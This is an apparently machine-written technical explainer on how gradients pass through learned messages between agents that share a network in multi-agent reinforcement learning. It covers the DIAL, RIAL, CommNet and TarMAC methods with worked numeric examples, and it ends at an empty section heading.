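# Backpropagation through messages between agents that share a network

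## Shared weights, messages and two ways to estimate a gradient

Backpropagation through messages trains neural networks to communicate with one another. One network sends another a message as a list of numbers, and the training algorithm carries the second network's error back through those numbers into the weights that produced them. The technique belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs, called agents, act in a shared environment and improve by trial and error. Often all the agents run the same network, and sometimes each agent receives its own reward. When both are true, it is not obvious whether the sender's or the receiver's rewards train a message.

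### Partial views and separate pay

An agent in such a system sees only part of its environment. At each time step, agent i receives an observation and draws an action a_i from its policy, a function that assigns a probability to every available action. Here the policy is a neural network with weights θ. One observation rarely gives an agent enough information, so most policies use the whole history of observations, which a recurrent network condenses into a hidden state. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that policies that use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory. In the formulas below, o_i stands for everything agent i has observed so far. Messages give agents information beyond their own observations. The sender, agent i, emits a message m_i, and the receiver, agent j, chooses its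 action a_j based on both o_j and m_i.

After each round of actions, the environment issues rewards. Agent i's return from time step t is the discounted sum of its rewards, G_i = r_i,t + γ r_i,t+1 + γ² r_i,t+2 + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Under a team reward, every agent receives the same reward, so G_i = G_j. Amato's text covers this cooperative case. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) instead gives each agent its own reward function, and each agent's policy should maximise its own return, given what the other agents do.

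The choice between team and individual rewards changes which behaviour is best. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes two agents that collect scattered resources and lose a little reward with every time step. With a team reward, the best plan is to divide the resources so that the job ends quickly. With individual rewards, an agent may do better to go first for a resource close to the other agent, even if the whole job then takes longer. Team rewards also create a credit assignment problem. If agent A walks away from a resource just as agent B picks one up, the team reward is positive, so the update may make A's bad move more likely. Individual rewards reduce this problem, though an agent's reward can still depend on what the others do.

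Many systems also use centralised training with decentralised execution. The training program may use information that no single agent will have afterwards, such as the true state of the environment or the other agents' policies. The trained agents then act on their own observations and whatever messages the channel allows. Backpropagation through messages needs centralised training because the algorithm has to differentiate through the sender's and receiver's computations together, but no gradients pass between agents during execution.

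### Weights in common, gradients in common

With parameter sharing, all agents use the same weights, each on its own observations. According to *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the practice goes back to work by Tan in 1993 and entered deep reinforcement learning in 2017. The agents can still behave differently because their inputs differ, and many systems add each agent's index to its input so that the agents can specialise.

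A cross-agent gradient is something else. It is the derivative of one agent's loss with respect to what another agent's copy of the network computed. Let L_i and L_j be the losses of the two agents, that is, the quantities that gradient descent lowers in order to raise their returns. Write θ_i for the weights as used in agent i's copy. If the copies share their weights, θ_i and θ_j are the same numbers, and the subscript only marks the place of use. The derivative of L_i + L_j then has four terms:

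∂L_i/∂θ_i + ∂L_j/∂θ_j + ∂L_j/∂θ_i + ∂L_i/∂θ_j

The terms ∂L_i/∂θ_i and ∂L_j/∂θ_j backpropagate each agent's loss through its own computations. The cross-agent gradient ∂L_j/∂θ_i backpropagates the receiver's loss through the message m_i into the sender's copy of the weights. If agent j sends nothing to agent i, ∂L_i/∂θ_j is zero. Whether the cross-agent terms exist depends on how the message is sent, while parameter sharing determines only whether the optimiser adds all these terms into one set of weights.

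Agents can therefore share weights without passing gradients through messages, or pass gradients without sharing weights. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) describes systems with every combination of the two. Its method RIAL treats a message as another discrete choice and passes no gradient between agents, but in one version all agents share a network. Its method DIAL passes the receiver's error back to the sender, and in one version each agent has its own weights. *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (2023) adapts DIAL by giving each agent one network for actions and a small separate one for messages. Gradients from a receiver's action network go to the message network of every agent that sent it a message.

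Sharing weights is enough to mix the agents' outcomes to some extent. Christianos and colleagues trained ten agents on a movement-only task in which each had to reach landmarks of its own colour. A shared network that received the agent's index did much worse as the number of colours grew. The drop was visible at three colours, and a wider network did not fix it. They observe that when agents update shared weights for their own objectives, they tend to erase what other agents need. So even if a builder blocks every gradient between agents, each agent's returns still shape the shared network.

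The builder still keeps a rule for assigning credit. Suppose a message misleads the receiver and the receiver loses reward. Without a cross-agent gradient, the receiver's loss adjusts how the network acts on such a message. Any change to how the network writes messages is a side effect in layers that serve both purposes. With a cross-agent gradient, the same loss also directly adjusts the writing to make the next message more useful to the receiver.

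### One message, two estimators

The smallest case that shows the mechanism is a chain in which the sender's observation o_i leads to a message m_i, the message to the receiver's action a_j, and the action to the rewards. The episode ends there, so each agent's return is its single reward.

The last link rules out plain backpropagation. The environment pays a reward for an action, but it supplies no derivative of that reward. Reinforcement learning gets round this with the score-function gradient, also known as REINFORCE. Let x be a random choice with probability p(x), which depends on θ, and let f(x) be the payoff that follows. Then

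∇E[f(x)] = Σ f(x) ∇p(x) = Σ p(x) f(x) ∇log p(x) = E[f(x) ∇log p(x)]

The middle step uses the identity ∇p = p ∇log p. The resulting estimator samples a choice, evaluates f, and raises the log-probability of that choice in proportion to f. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) points out that this needs only sampled values of f and works for discrete choices. The estimate is noisy, and its variance often grows in proportion to the number of sampled variables. The paper's alternative, the pathwise derivative, differentiates through the computation and usually has lower variance, but it requires a continuous path.

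The receiver's action needs the score-function gradient in any case. The designer can choose how to train the message, and *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) classifies methods by this choice. "Reinforced" methods use a reinforcement learning procedure, while "differentiable" methods backpropagate gradients from the receivers.

Take the differentiable message first. The sender computes m_i directly from o_i, without any random draw. The receiver's loss is L_j = −G_j log π_θ(a_j | o_j, m_i), where π_θ is the policy and G_j counts as a constant. By the chain rule,

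∂L_j/∂θ_i = −G_j · ∂log π_θ(a_j | o_j, m_i)/∂m_i · ∂m_i/∂θ_i

This expression does not include the sender's return G_i. The update changes the message to make the receiver's action more likely if the receiver's return was positive, and less likely if it was negative.

When the sender samples its message m_i from a set of possible messages with probabilities π_θ(m_i | o_i), the receiver gets the sampled message, which has no derivative with respect to those probabilities. Schulman and colleagues say the sampled message "blocks" the path from the sender's weights to the receiver's action. The sender therefore needs its own loss, −W log π_θ(m_i | o_i), where W is the return the designer assigns to the message.

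An invented example shows how much that factor matters. Let θ consist of two weights, u for writing messages and v for reading them, both equal to 1. The sender sees a resource (o_i = 1) that the receiver is closer to but cannot see. If the receiver goes and collects it, G_j = 1 and G_i = 0. If the receiver stays, the sender walks the longer distance to collect it, so G_i = 0.5 and G_j = 0.

With a differentiable message, m_i = u · o_i = 1, and the receiver goes with probability σ(v · m_i) = 0.73, where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the receiver goes, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to u is 0.27. Training multiplies this by G_j = 1, so u increases. With a sampled message, the sender sends 1 with probability σ(u · o_i) = 0.73 and 0 otherwise, and a receiver that gets 0 goes half the time. If the sender sends 1 and the receiver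 goes, the derivative of the message's log-probability with respect to u is again 0.27, but training multiplies it by the sender's own return, which is zero, so u doesn't change. The updates to u, averaged over all possible outcomes, are as follows.

| Message | Return that multiplies the update | Average push on u |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiable | the receiver's own, G_j | +0.197 |
| Sampled | the sender's own, G_i | −0.023 |
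| Sampled | a team reward, G_i + G_j paid to both | +0.023 |

Only the signs of the gradients can be compared, because u plays a different role in a sampled message than in a differentiable one. When a sampled message is trained on the sender's own return, the sender learns to keep the resource to itself. With a differentiable message, the sender learns to report the resource, although it receives no reward from the environment for doing so. Training the sampled message on the team reward reverses the sign of its gradient without passing any derivative between the agents.

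Sampling a message thus keeps the agents' training separate only if W is the sender's own return, and the score-function method doesn't require this. Schulman and colleagues prove a general rule for a single objective, the sum of all costs in the graph, and the rule weights the log-probability of each sampled choice by the sum of the costs downstream of it. A designer who applies the rule to the summed rewards of all agents will train the sender on G_i + G_j, even if the environment rewards each agent individually. *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (Rita, Michel and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps two objectives in a game between one sender and one receiver with separate networks. The sender's reward multiplies the log-probability of the message, and the receiver's reward multiplies the log-probability of the action. Under a team reward the two rewards are equal, so the receiver's successes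 and mistakes train the sender through the reward.

Rita and colleagues also describe the differentiable alternative, in which a continuous approximation such as the Gumbel-Softmax replaces the discrete draw and lets the receiver's error flow back to the sender. They suggest it for agents that cooperate fully and optimise the same signal, but call it less realistic as a model of language because the error passes between the agents "as if they were mentally connected". The choice of method is mostly a matter of realism and convenience when agents share a goal, but it changes what the sender learns when they have individual rewards.

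A designer can also end the backward path with an operation called stop-gradient, which passes a value forward unchanged and sets its derivative to zero. Rita and colleagues apply it to the reward, so that the optimiser treats the reward as a fixed multiplier. Applying it to m_i where the message enters the receiver leaves the receiver's input unchanged and removes ∂L_j/∂θ_i. In the example above, u would then get no update from the receiver's loss. It would get no update from anywhere else either, because a differentiable message has no log-probability for the sender's own return to multiply. The sender would therefore need some other source of training to learn what to say.

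This matters when someone runs many copies of one model and wants each copy to learn only from its own outcomes. Without messages, separate rewards confine each return to the computations of the agent that earned it, provided each loss uses only its own agent's return. With differentiable messages, this confinement can fail even if the rewards don't change, because L_j can train the messages agent i sends even when L_j contains only agent j's return.

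## How DIAL sends the receiver's error back to the sender

Foerster and colleagues built DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning) around the cross-agent gradient. Its agents use Q-learning, so they learn values instead of a policy. For each available action, the network outputs a Q-value, a prediction of the return if the agent takes that action now and the actions with the highest Q-values afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but it takes a random one with a small probability (5% in these experiments) to keep exploring.

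Training compares each prediction with what happened next. Suppose agent j takes action a_j at time step t, after reading a message that agent i sent one step earlier. Agent j's temporal-difference error, or TD error, is

δ_j,t = y_j,t − Q(o_j,t, m_i,t−1, a_j,t)

The target y_j,t is the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action, or the reward alone if the episode ends there. The loss L_j is the sum of agent j's squared TD errors. The next Q-value comes from an older, frozen copy of the weights, and the whole target is held constant during optimisation.

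### RIAL: the message as an action

The simpler method in the paper, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), has each agent choose a message as well as an action. The network outputs one set of Q-values for actions in the environment and another for the possible messages, and the agent picks from each set separately. An agent with 4 actions and 16 messages needs 20 outputs, whereas a Q-value for every combination would need 64.

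The Q-value of a message predicts the sender's return after sending it, and the sender's TD error corrects the prediction. The receiver affects this correction only through the rewards that reach the sender. Foerster and colleagues also made two changes to standard deep Q-learning that they found essential. They turned off experience replay, which trains on stored past episodes, because those episodes become misleading as the other agents change. They also gave each agent its own last action and message as inputs.

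RIAL agents have trouble learning to communicate at first. A useful message leads to reward only if the receiver interprets it correctly and acts on it. Otherwise, the sender learns to avoid the message, and the receiver has no chance to learn what it means. Random exploration rarely produces a useful message and the right response to it together.

### DIAL: the message as an activation

In DIAL the network has Q-values only for actions in the environment. Alongside them it outputs the message itself, a list of real numbers m_i, which skips the action selection step. On its way to the receiver, the message goes through a component called the discretise/regularise unit, which works differently in training and in execution:

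- In training, m̂_i = logistic(m_i + noise), with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ.
- In execution, m̂_i = 1 if m_i > 0, and 0 otherwise.

The receiver gets numbers between 0 and 1 during training and bits during execution, as the task requires. The random noise doesn't block the gradient as a sampled message does, because the noise's distribution does not depend on the weights. The derivative of m̂_i with respect to m_i is therefore m̂_i(1 − m̂_i) for every draw of the noise.

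The noise stops the network from relying on precision that it will lose at execution, when each message is cut to one bit. A noiseless real number could carry a digit, a colour and much else, most of which the cut would remove. The inputs that a logistic function maps to values between 0.01 and 0.99 span about ten units. With σ = 2, two messages six standard deviations apart are twelve units apart, so hardly more than two distinguishable values fit. When Foerster and colleagues trained DIAL without noise on one of their tasks, the activations bunched in the middle of the range. With noise, they split into two clusters, which remain distinct when the messages are reduced to one bit.

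An appendix to Foerster and colleagues' paper measures how the mismatch between training and execution affects performance in a game where two agents tell each other handwritten digits. With noise of σ = 0.5, the ratio of the reward at execution to the reward in training was about 0.7 when the agents could exchange only one bit, and above 1 when they could exchange four, which is enough to tell ten digits apart. When bits were scarce, the network encoded extra information in its real-valued messages and lost it at execution. Enough noise always prevented this, even where the extra information would have raised the reward in training.

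DIAL also gives the sender more informative feedback than RIAL. RIAL's TD error corrects the Q-value of the message the agent sent and contains no information about the alternatives, while DIAL's gradient gives the direction in which to change each number in the message. DIAL also needs fewer outputs, since it can encode 16 possible messages with four outputs, one for each bit, where RIAL needs 16.

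### The backward pass

When the episode ends, the algorithm works through the time steps from the last to the first. At each step it adds the ordinary Q-learning gradient, ∂(δ_i,t)²/∂θ, for every agent. It then computes a message gradient μ_i,t, which collects the effect of agent i's message on the errors that come after it:

μ_i,t = Σ_{j≠i} [ ∂(δ_j,t+1)²/∂m̂_i,t + μ_j,t+1 · ∂m̂_j,t+1/∂m̂_i,t ]

The term ∂(δ_j,t+1)²/∂m̂_i,t covers the receiver's error at the step where it reads the message. The product covers what happens further downstream. The message changes what the receiver writes next, and μ_j,t+1 already contains the effect of that next message on later errors. The algorithm runs backwards so that this value is ready when it is needed. Finally, it carries μ_i,t through the noise unit into the sender's weights by adding

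μ_i,t · ∂m̂_i,t/∂m_i,t · ∂m_i,t/∂θ

to the total gradient. This is the cross-agent gradient ∂L_j/∂θ_i again, with a squared prediction error in place of the score-function loss.

A three-step episode with two agents shows the recursion at work. Agent 1 sends a message at step 1. Agent 2 reads it at step 2 and replies, and agent 1 reads the reply at step 3, where the episode ends. The gradient for the opening message is then

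μ_1,1 = ∂(δ_2,2)²/∂m̂_1,1 + ∂(δ_1,3)²/∂m̂_2,2 · ∂m̂_2,2/∂m̂_1,1

Agent 1's own error at step 3 trains its opening message only through agent 2's reply. Without that reply, only agent 2's error would train the message.

The gradient can also exclude replies by design. In the DIAL variant of *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning*, the message network doesn't take incoming messages as input, so the derivative ∂m̂_j,t+1/∂m̂_i,t is zero and no error travels back through a chain of messages. This was possible because the agents only had to pass on part of what they observed. The paper warns that this design may not work when agents have to communicate about a strategy.

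Anyone who implements the published pseudocode line by line should correct three things:

- It adds the gradient of the squared errors to the weights, which would increase the errors. The update needs a minus sign.
- It sets the gradient of the receiver's next error to zero unless t < T − 1, where T is the last step. Because the receiver reads a message one step after the sender writes it, this rule would leave the only useful message in a two-step game untrained. The condition should be t < T.
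- The recursion has no term for the receiver's hidden state, through which a message can affect the receiver's predictions several steps later without any further message.

Foerster's doctoral thesis, *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), reprints the algorithm with the same three problems. An implementation avoids all three if it records the whole episode as one computation, applies automatic differentiation to the summed loss, minimises that loss and keeps the targets constant.

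DIAL's need for whole episodes is a practical drawback. Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues combined DIAL with a learning method that replays isolated steps in *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), so they had to keep a separate store of complete episodes, with flags on the steps where a message got through. In their maze, the sender knows which of two exits is right and can tell the receiver only from a working phone booth. The reward is 1 for the right exit and −0.5 for the wrong one, so guessing averages 0.25. The full method scored much higher than that, but dropped to the level of guessing when they removed DIAL.

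As Foerster points out, the method also works only for what game theorists call cheap talk, messages that have no effect on the environment. In the card game Hanabi, players can communicate only through their moves, and part of a move's effect comes through the rules of the game, which are not differentiable.

### Why the sender's own error can teach it nothing

Foerster and colleagues use a small game in an appendix to explain why DIAL can learn where RIAL gets stuck. Agent 1 sees a random bit s1 and sends a one-bit message. Agent 2 sees the message and another random bit s2, then chooses a binary action a2. The reward is (−1)^(s1+s2+a2), which is +1 if the sum is even and −1 if it is odd. Agent 2 could get +1 every time if it knew s1.

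At first agent 2 ignores the message. Whatever agent 1 sees and sends, agent 2's bit and action are equally likely to produce +1 or −1, so the expected reward is zero. Agent 1's Q-value for either message is also zero, so its expected TD error is 0 − 0 = 0. Single episodes still produce errors of +1 and −1, but these raise and lower the Q-values equally often and favour neither message.

In DIAL, the gradient multiplies the receiver's error δ by ∂Q/∂m, the sensitivity of the receiver's prediction to the message. This factor also depends on s2 and a2, and it changes sign together with the reward. In an invented example that ignores the noise unit, the message is 0.2 when s1 = 0 and −0.2 when s1 = 1, and the receiver predicts Q = 0.5m when s2 + a2 is even and Q = −0.5m when it is odd. Gradient descent moves the message in the direction of δ · ∂Q/∂m (leaving out a constant factor of 2).

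| s1 | s2 + a2 | Reward | Q | δ | ∂Q/∂m | Push on m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | +1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.45 |
| 0 | odd | −1 | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.5 | +0.45 |
| 1 | even | −1 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| 1 | odd | +1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.45 |

For each value of s1, the rewards average to zero, but the gradients that reach the message do not. The message for s1 = 0 goes up and the message for s1 = 1 goes down, so they become easier to tell apart.

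DIAL would also be stuck if the receiver's prediction did not depend on the message at all, because ∂Q/∂m would be zero. A randomly initialised network nearly always depends on its inputs to some extent, which is enough for learning to start. RIAL is stuck only while the receiver's actions are unrelated to the message. Once the actions begin to depend on the message, so do the sender's returns.

The example therefore explains a slow start, but it is weaker evidence about why RIAL did worse in the experiments. The 2016 paper uses it to explain why DIAL handles random rewards better. Foerster later calls it a thought experiment and attributes DIAL's advantage to the high-dimensional input instead.

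### The switch riddle and the digit games

Foerster and colleagues tested RIAL and DIAL on three tasks, with and without parameter sharing. Their baseline was a shared network whose agents could not communicate. They divided every score by the best average reward that a player with access to the true state could achieve. They believed their deep networks were the first to learn communication protocols in environments with sequences and raw images.

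In the switch riddle, a warden puts one randomly chosen prisoner each day in a room with a light switch. The prisoner sees the switch, can change it, and may announce that all the prisoners have now been in the room. The agents get 1 if the announcement is correct, −1 if it is false, and 0 if nobody makes one before time runs out. The switch is a one-bit message that only the prisoner in the room can read. The time limit was 6 days for three prisoners and 10 for four. Even with four prisoners, Foerster and colleagues count 4^354288 possible joint policies.

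With three agents, all four methods learned an optimal policy within 5,000 epochs and clearly beat the baseline. DIAL with a shared network was the fastest. In the protocol its agents learned, from the third day on, one position of the switch meant that one prisoner had already visited, and the other meant that two had. With four agents, DIAL with a shared network was again the best, while RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents with no channel. DIAL with separate networks did about as well as RIAL with a shared one, so the gradient made up for much of what the agents lost by not sharing weights.

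A reviewer of Foerster and colleagues' paper pointed out that DIAL no longer found the optimal policy with four agents, even with about ten times as much training. The reviewer doubted that the method would scale to many agents and asked for larger tasks.

The other two tasks use MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. In colour-digit MNIST, each of two agents sees a digit in red or green. Both send one bit and then choose a binary action. Write c_i for the colour of agent i's digit, as 0 or 1, and d_i for the digit's value. Agent i's reward is

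r_i = 2(−1)^(a_i + c_i + d_j) + (−1)^(a_i + d_i + c_j)

The larger part of the reward depends on whether the other agent's digit is odd or even, and the smaller part on its colour. An agent that learns only the parity always gets the 2 points from the larger part, and the smaller part averages zero, so it earns 2 on average. An agent that learns only the colour earns 1 on average. An agent that learns both still averages 2, because it earns 3 when the two parts reward the same action and 1 when they conflict.

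In multi-step MNIST, the agents have five steps and can each send one bit per step. At the end, each agent guesses the other's digit, and they earn 0.5 for each correct guess. Only the first four messages arrive in time to be useful, so each agent has to encode its digit in four bits over four steps. DIAL with a shared network learned such a code and came close to the optimum.

DIAL did much better than the other methods on both colour-digit MNIST and multi-step MNIST, and parameter sharing was crucial for finding the best protocol. RIAL fluctuated around poor local solutions in the colour-digit game and failed to learn the multi-step game at all. The baseline stayed at zero in both.

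All three tasks used a team reward. Colour-digit MNIST comes closest to individual rewards because it defines a separate r_i for each agent, but Foerster and colleagues trained both agents on the sum r_1 + r_2. r_i does not depend on agent j's action in the environment or on agent i's own message. With separate rewards, an agent would therefore gain nothing directly from sending a useful bit, though the receiver's error would still train its messages. The experiments didn't test this case, so they only show how well the gradient works between agents that share every reward.

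### Prediction error and return

The message gradient also has a different aim from the one that a policy gradient would give it. As Lo and colleagues put it, the sender can adjust the message "to minimize the downstream loss". In DIAL that loss is the squared error of a prediction. Descending it changes the message in proportion to

δ_j · ∂Q/∂m_i

The update changes the message to raise the receiver's prediction if the outcome was better than predicted, and to lower it if the outcome was worse. If the receiver correctly predicts a bad outcome, there is no TD error, so that outcome does not change the message. The return affects the message only because the Q-values also determine the receiver's action. More accurate Q-values usually lead to better choices, but some information improves the predictions without helping the receiver choose.

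This invented example separates the two. The sender sees two independent random bits, s1 and s2, and may send one bit. The receiver sees only the message and chooses an action a, which is 0 or 1. It earns 1 if a = s1, plus 3 times s2 regardless of its action.

| Bit sent | What remains unpredictable | Variance of the error | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| s2 | whether a = s1 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| s1 | the 3 points from s2 | 2.25 | 2.5 |

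If the sender sends s2, the receiver knows whether it will get the 3 points but has to guess s1. It earns 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 on average, the same as with no message. If the sender sends s1, the receiver always gets the extra point and earns 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 on average, but its predictions are always off by 1.5 in one direction or the other. The squared error is nine times as large as with s2. No one-bit message gives a lower error than s2, so a DIAL sender that minimised the loss perfectly would send s2, even though it doesn't help the receiver earn more.

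The conflict arises only when the channel is narrow. With two bits, the sender could send both s1 and s2, and the receiver would have no error and would get the higher return. DIAL's noise unit is designed to keep the channel narrow, so anyone who uses it should check whether large parts of the reward are outside the receiver's control.

This problem doesn't show up in the published games because agents there need the same information to predict accurately and to act well. In colour-digit MNIST, sending the parity leaves a variance of 1 in the receiver's own part of the reward, compared with 4 for the colour, and also gives the higher return. In the riddle, the value of making an announcement depends on whether everyone has visited the room, which a prisoner must also know to decide whether to announce.

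Calling DIAL's sender altruistic is therefore too simple, since the gradient improves the receiver's forecasts and only indirectly its reward. A team reward would not help in the invented example, because the sender too would earn 2.0 instead of 2.5, but the receiver's squared error would still favour s2.

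## How CommNet and TarMAC pass a policy gradient through messages

CommNet and TarMAC send differentiable messages, as DIAL does, but their agents learn policies instead of Q-values, so the receiver's score-function loss trains the messages. The original work on both methods mainly involved teams with one shared reward.

### CommNet: the average of everyone else's hidden state

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced CommNet. All N agents run the same weights, and they go through several rounds of communication before anyone acts. With the superscript k counting the rounds, the equations are

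h_j^0 = r(o_j)

h_j^(k+1) = f^k(h_j^k, c_j^k)

c_j^(k+1) = 1/(N−1) · Σ_{i≠j} h_i^(k+1)

An encoder r turns agent j's observation into a hidden state h_j^0. In each round, a small network f^k combines the agent's hidden state with c_j^k, the average of the other agents' hidden states. After K rounds, a decoder turns h_j^K into a probability for each action, and the agent samples a_j. The sender's hidden state is itself the message, with no separate message output, and every receiver gets the same one.

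The input c_j^0 is zero on most tasks, so the agents receive no messages in the first round. The feedforward networks use K = 2, and the equations, taken literally, then let the agents exchange information only once. But the paper also numbers the networks f^k from 0 to K, which would allow two exchanges. Anyone who reproduces the results has to determine the number of exchanges first.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also describe three variants. In the first, each agent averages only the hidden states of agents within a certain range. In the second, a skip connection feeds h_j^0 into every later round. In the third, which is recurrent, each round is a time step in the environment, so a hidden state computed at step t reaches the other agents at step t + 1.

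### CommNet's training rule

Let s_t stand for all the agents' observations at time step t, a_t for all their actions, and G_t for the undiscounted sum of team rewards from step t on. After an episode, the training program changes the weights by

Δθ = Σ_t [ (G_t − b_t) · ∂log p(a_t | s_t)/∂θ − α · ∂(G_t − b_t)²/∂θ ]

The network that produces the action probabilities has an extra output, the baseline b_t, which predicts G_t. The difference G_t − b_t estimates the advantage of the actions taken. The first term uses this difference only as a multiplier, so an implementation has to hold b_t constant there. The second term trains the baseline to predict the return, with α = 0.03 in all experiments.

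The agents sample their actions separately once the rounds are over, so log p(a_t | s_t) is the sum of log π(a_j) over all agents. Let u_i^k be the derivative of this sum with respect to agent i's hidden state in round k. The last hidden state affects only the agent's own action, so

u_i^K = ∂log π(a_i)/∂h_i^K

In earlier rounds, from k = K − 1 down to k = 1, the derivative has two parts:

u_i^k = u_i^(k+1) · ∂f^k/∂h_i^k + 1/(N−1) · Σ_{j≠i} u_j^(k+1) · ∂f^k/∂c_j^k

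The first part runs through agent i's own next state. The sum over j carries the gradient from the other agents' actions back to agent i's hidden state. Each of the N−1 receivers contributes 1/(N−1) of its derivative, so the sum is the average of the receivers' derivatives. If two receivers' derivatives point in different directions, they are still averaged into the gradient for the same hidden state, which also affects the sender's own action.

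The derivative of log π(a_j) reaches another agent's hidden state along these paths:

- It enters h_i^(K−1) directly through the average that agent j reads before acting.
- With more rounds, it also travels through intermediaries. If K = 3, agent 1's state in round 1 changes agent 2's state in round 2, which changes agent 3's state in round 3. Agent 3's action therefore trains agent 1 even if the two are out of range of each other, as long as agent 2 is near both.
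- In the recurrent variant, it travels back through time. Agent i's state at step t receives derivatives from the other agents' actions at t + 1 and later, and each of these is multiplied by the advantage at the later step.
- From any state it has reached, it continues into the agent's earlier states and its encoder. Skip connections shorten this route but don't create a new link between agents.

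Public code limits how far errors travel back through time. According to the README of *Communication Neural Network (CommNet)*, a copy of the original code, the code unrolls recurrent networks for a limited number of steps, 10 by default, to keep training stable. The example commands for *IC3Net* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018), a later system that includes CommNet as an option, set the parameter detach_gap to 10, apparently for the same purpose. With either setting, errors still pass between agents within each ten-step window.

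### Better choices or better predictions

In DIAL, the receiver's error in predicting its return changes the message. In CommNet, the policy term changes it in proportion to

(G_t − b_t) · ∂log π(a_j)/∂m_i

where m_i is the hidden state that the receiver reads. If things went better than the baseline predicted, the message moves so that the receiver's action becomes more probable. If they went worse, it moves the other way. The baseline makes this estimate less noisy without changing its average, because the derivatives of the log-probabilities average to zero over the actions the receiver might sample.

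In the earlier two-bit example, a DIAL sender would send s2, which only predicts whether the receiver gets 3 points, instead of s1, which the receiver needs to choose its action. With a policy gradient, the 3 points cancel out on average because they are the same for both actions. Only the point for matching s1 is left, so the sender learns to send s1.

The baseline's prediction error also reaches the messages through the baseline's own loss, because the same network produces the baseline and the actions, and the CommNet update differentiates the baseline with respect to all the weights. The README gives the same default weight, 0.03, for this loss term and lists no option that stops its gradient at a message.

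Whether a weight of 0.03 is small depends on the scale of the rewards. In the example, suppose the baseline sees only what the receiver sees, and score each way of communicating by the average return minus α times the squared prediction error, which is roughly what the update increases. Sending s1 scores 2.5 − 0.03 · 2.25 = 2.43, and sending s2 scores 2.0 − 0.03 · 0.25 = 1.99. If all rewards are ten times as large, the returns grow tenfold but the squared errors grow a hundredfold. Sending s1 then scores 25 − 6.75 = 18.25 and sending s2 scores 20 − 0.75 = 19.25, so the baseline loss makes the useless bit score higher. Scaling down the rewards or choosing a smaller α can prevent this.

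### TarMAC: signatures, queries and attention

An average gives every message the same weight. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2019), in *TarMAC*, let the sender and the receiver jointly determine how much each message counts. Each agent has a recurrent network whose hidden state h_i produces an action distribution and a message. The message has two parts, a signature k_i (16 numbers), which encodes what kind of agent should read the message, and a value v_i (32 numbers), which is the content. At the next time step, each receiver computes a query q_j from its own hidden state and compares it with every signature:

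w_ji = exp(q_j · k_i / √d_k) / Σ_n exp(q_j · k_n / √d_k)

c_j = Σ_i w_ji · v_i

Here d_k is the length of the signature. The first formula is a softmax, which turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1. The receiver's input c_j is the weighted average of all the values, including its own. Das and colleagues found that this self-attention improved performance, for instance when an agent has reached its goal and only needs to stay there.

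TarMAC's published time indices are circular. The query for step t + 1 comes from the hidden state at t + 1, which depends on the input that the query selects. The formula for further rounds combines the new input with the hidden state from step t, so the receiver presumably forms its query from the step t state.

For a second round within the same time step, each agent computes an updated state, h′_j = tanh(W · [c_j, h_j]), where W is a weight matrix. It then produces a new signature, value and query from h′_j and repeats the attention step. The agent takes the result of the last round as input at the next time step. Every operation is differentiable, and Das and colleagues train the messages by backpropagation from the task reward.

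### How attention weights divide the gradient

Let g_j be the derivative of receiver j's log-probability with respect to its input c_j, multiplied by the estimated value of its action. By the chain rule, the push on the value that agent i sent is

w_ji · g_j

and the push on agent i's signature is

w_ji · [g_j · (v_i − c_j)] · q_j / √d_k

The gradients on the value and the signature both contain the attention weight, so the gradient a sender gets from a receiver is proportional to how closely that receiver attended to its message. The signature's gradient also depends on whether v_i would have helped the receiver more than the mixture it got. If so, the update moves the signature towards the receiver's query, which raises the weight next time.

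A made-up example with three agents shows how attention weights divide the gradient among senders. Each message value is a single number, and the gradients with respect to the receivers' inputs are g_1 = 0.5, g_2 = 1 and g_3 = −2. Agent 1 puts weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the messages of agents 1, 2 and 3. Agent 2's weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and agent 3's are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The last column shows the gradient each agent would get from the other two if every receiver took a plain average of the others' messages, as in CommNet.

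| Sender | From agent 1's loss | From agent 2's loss | From agent 3's loss | Total from the other two | Same total with plain averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.20 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Agent 2 | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.75 |
| Agent 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −1.60 | +0.15 | +0.75 |

Given the same experience, TarMAC would raise agent 1's message because attention makes agent 2's loss dominate its training, while CommNet would lower it because, under plain averaging, agent 3's larger gradient outweighs agent 2's.

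A receiver's influence on a sender depends on the receiver's own gradient as well as its attention weight. Agent 3 barely attends to agent 1 but still contributes −0.20 because its own gradient is large. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so some of the gradient from every receiver's loss reaches every sender. With two rounds of communication, the gradient can also reach a sender through a third agent.

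Das and colleagues give an example of such weights after training. Four agents move across a grid of coloured shapes, each looking for its own target. When agent 2 passes something blue, agent 4, which is looking for blue, starts to attend to agent 2's messages. At that moment, agent 4's loss trains mostly agent 2's message, along with the signature that helped agent 4 find it.

### The critic in TarMAC

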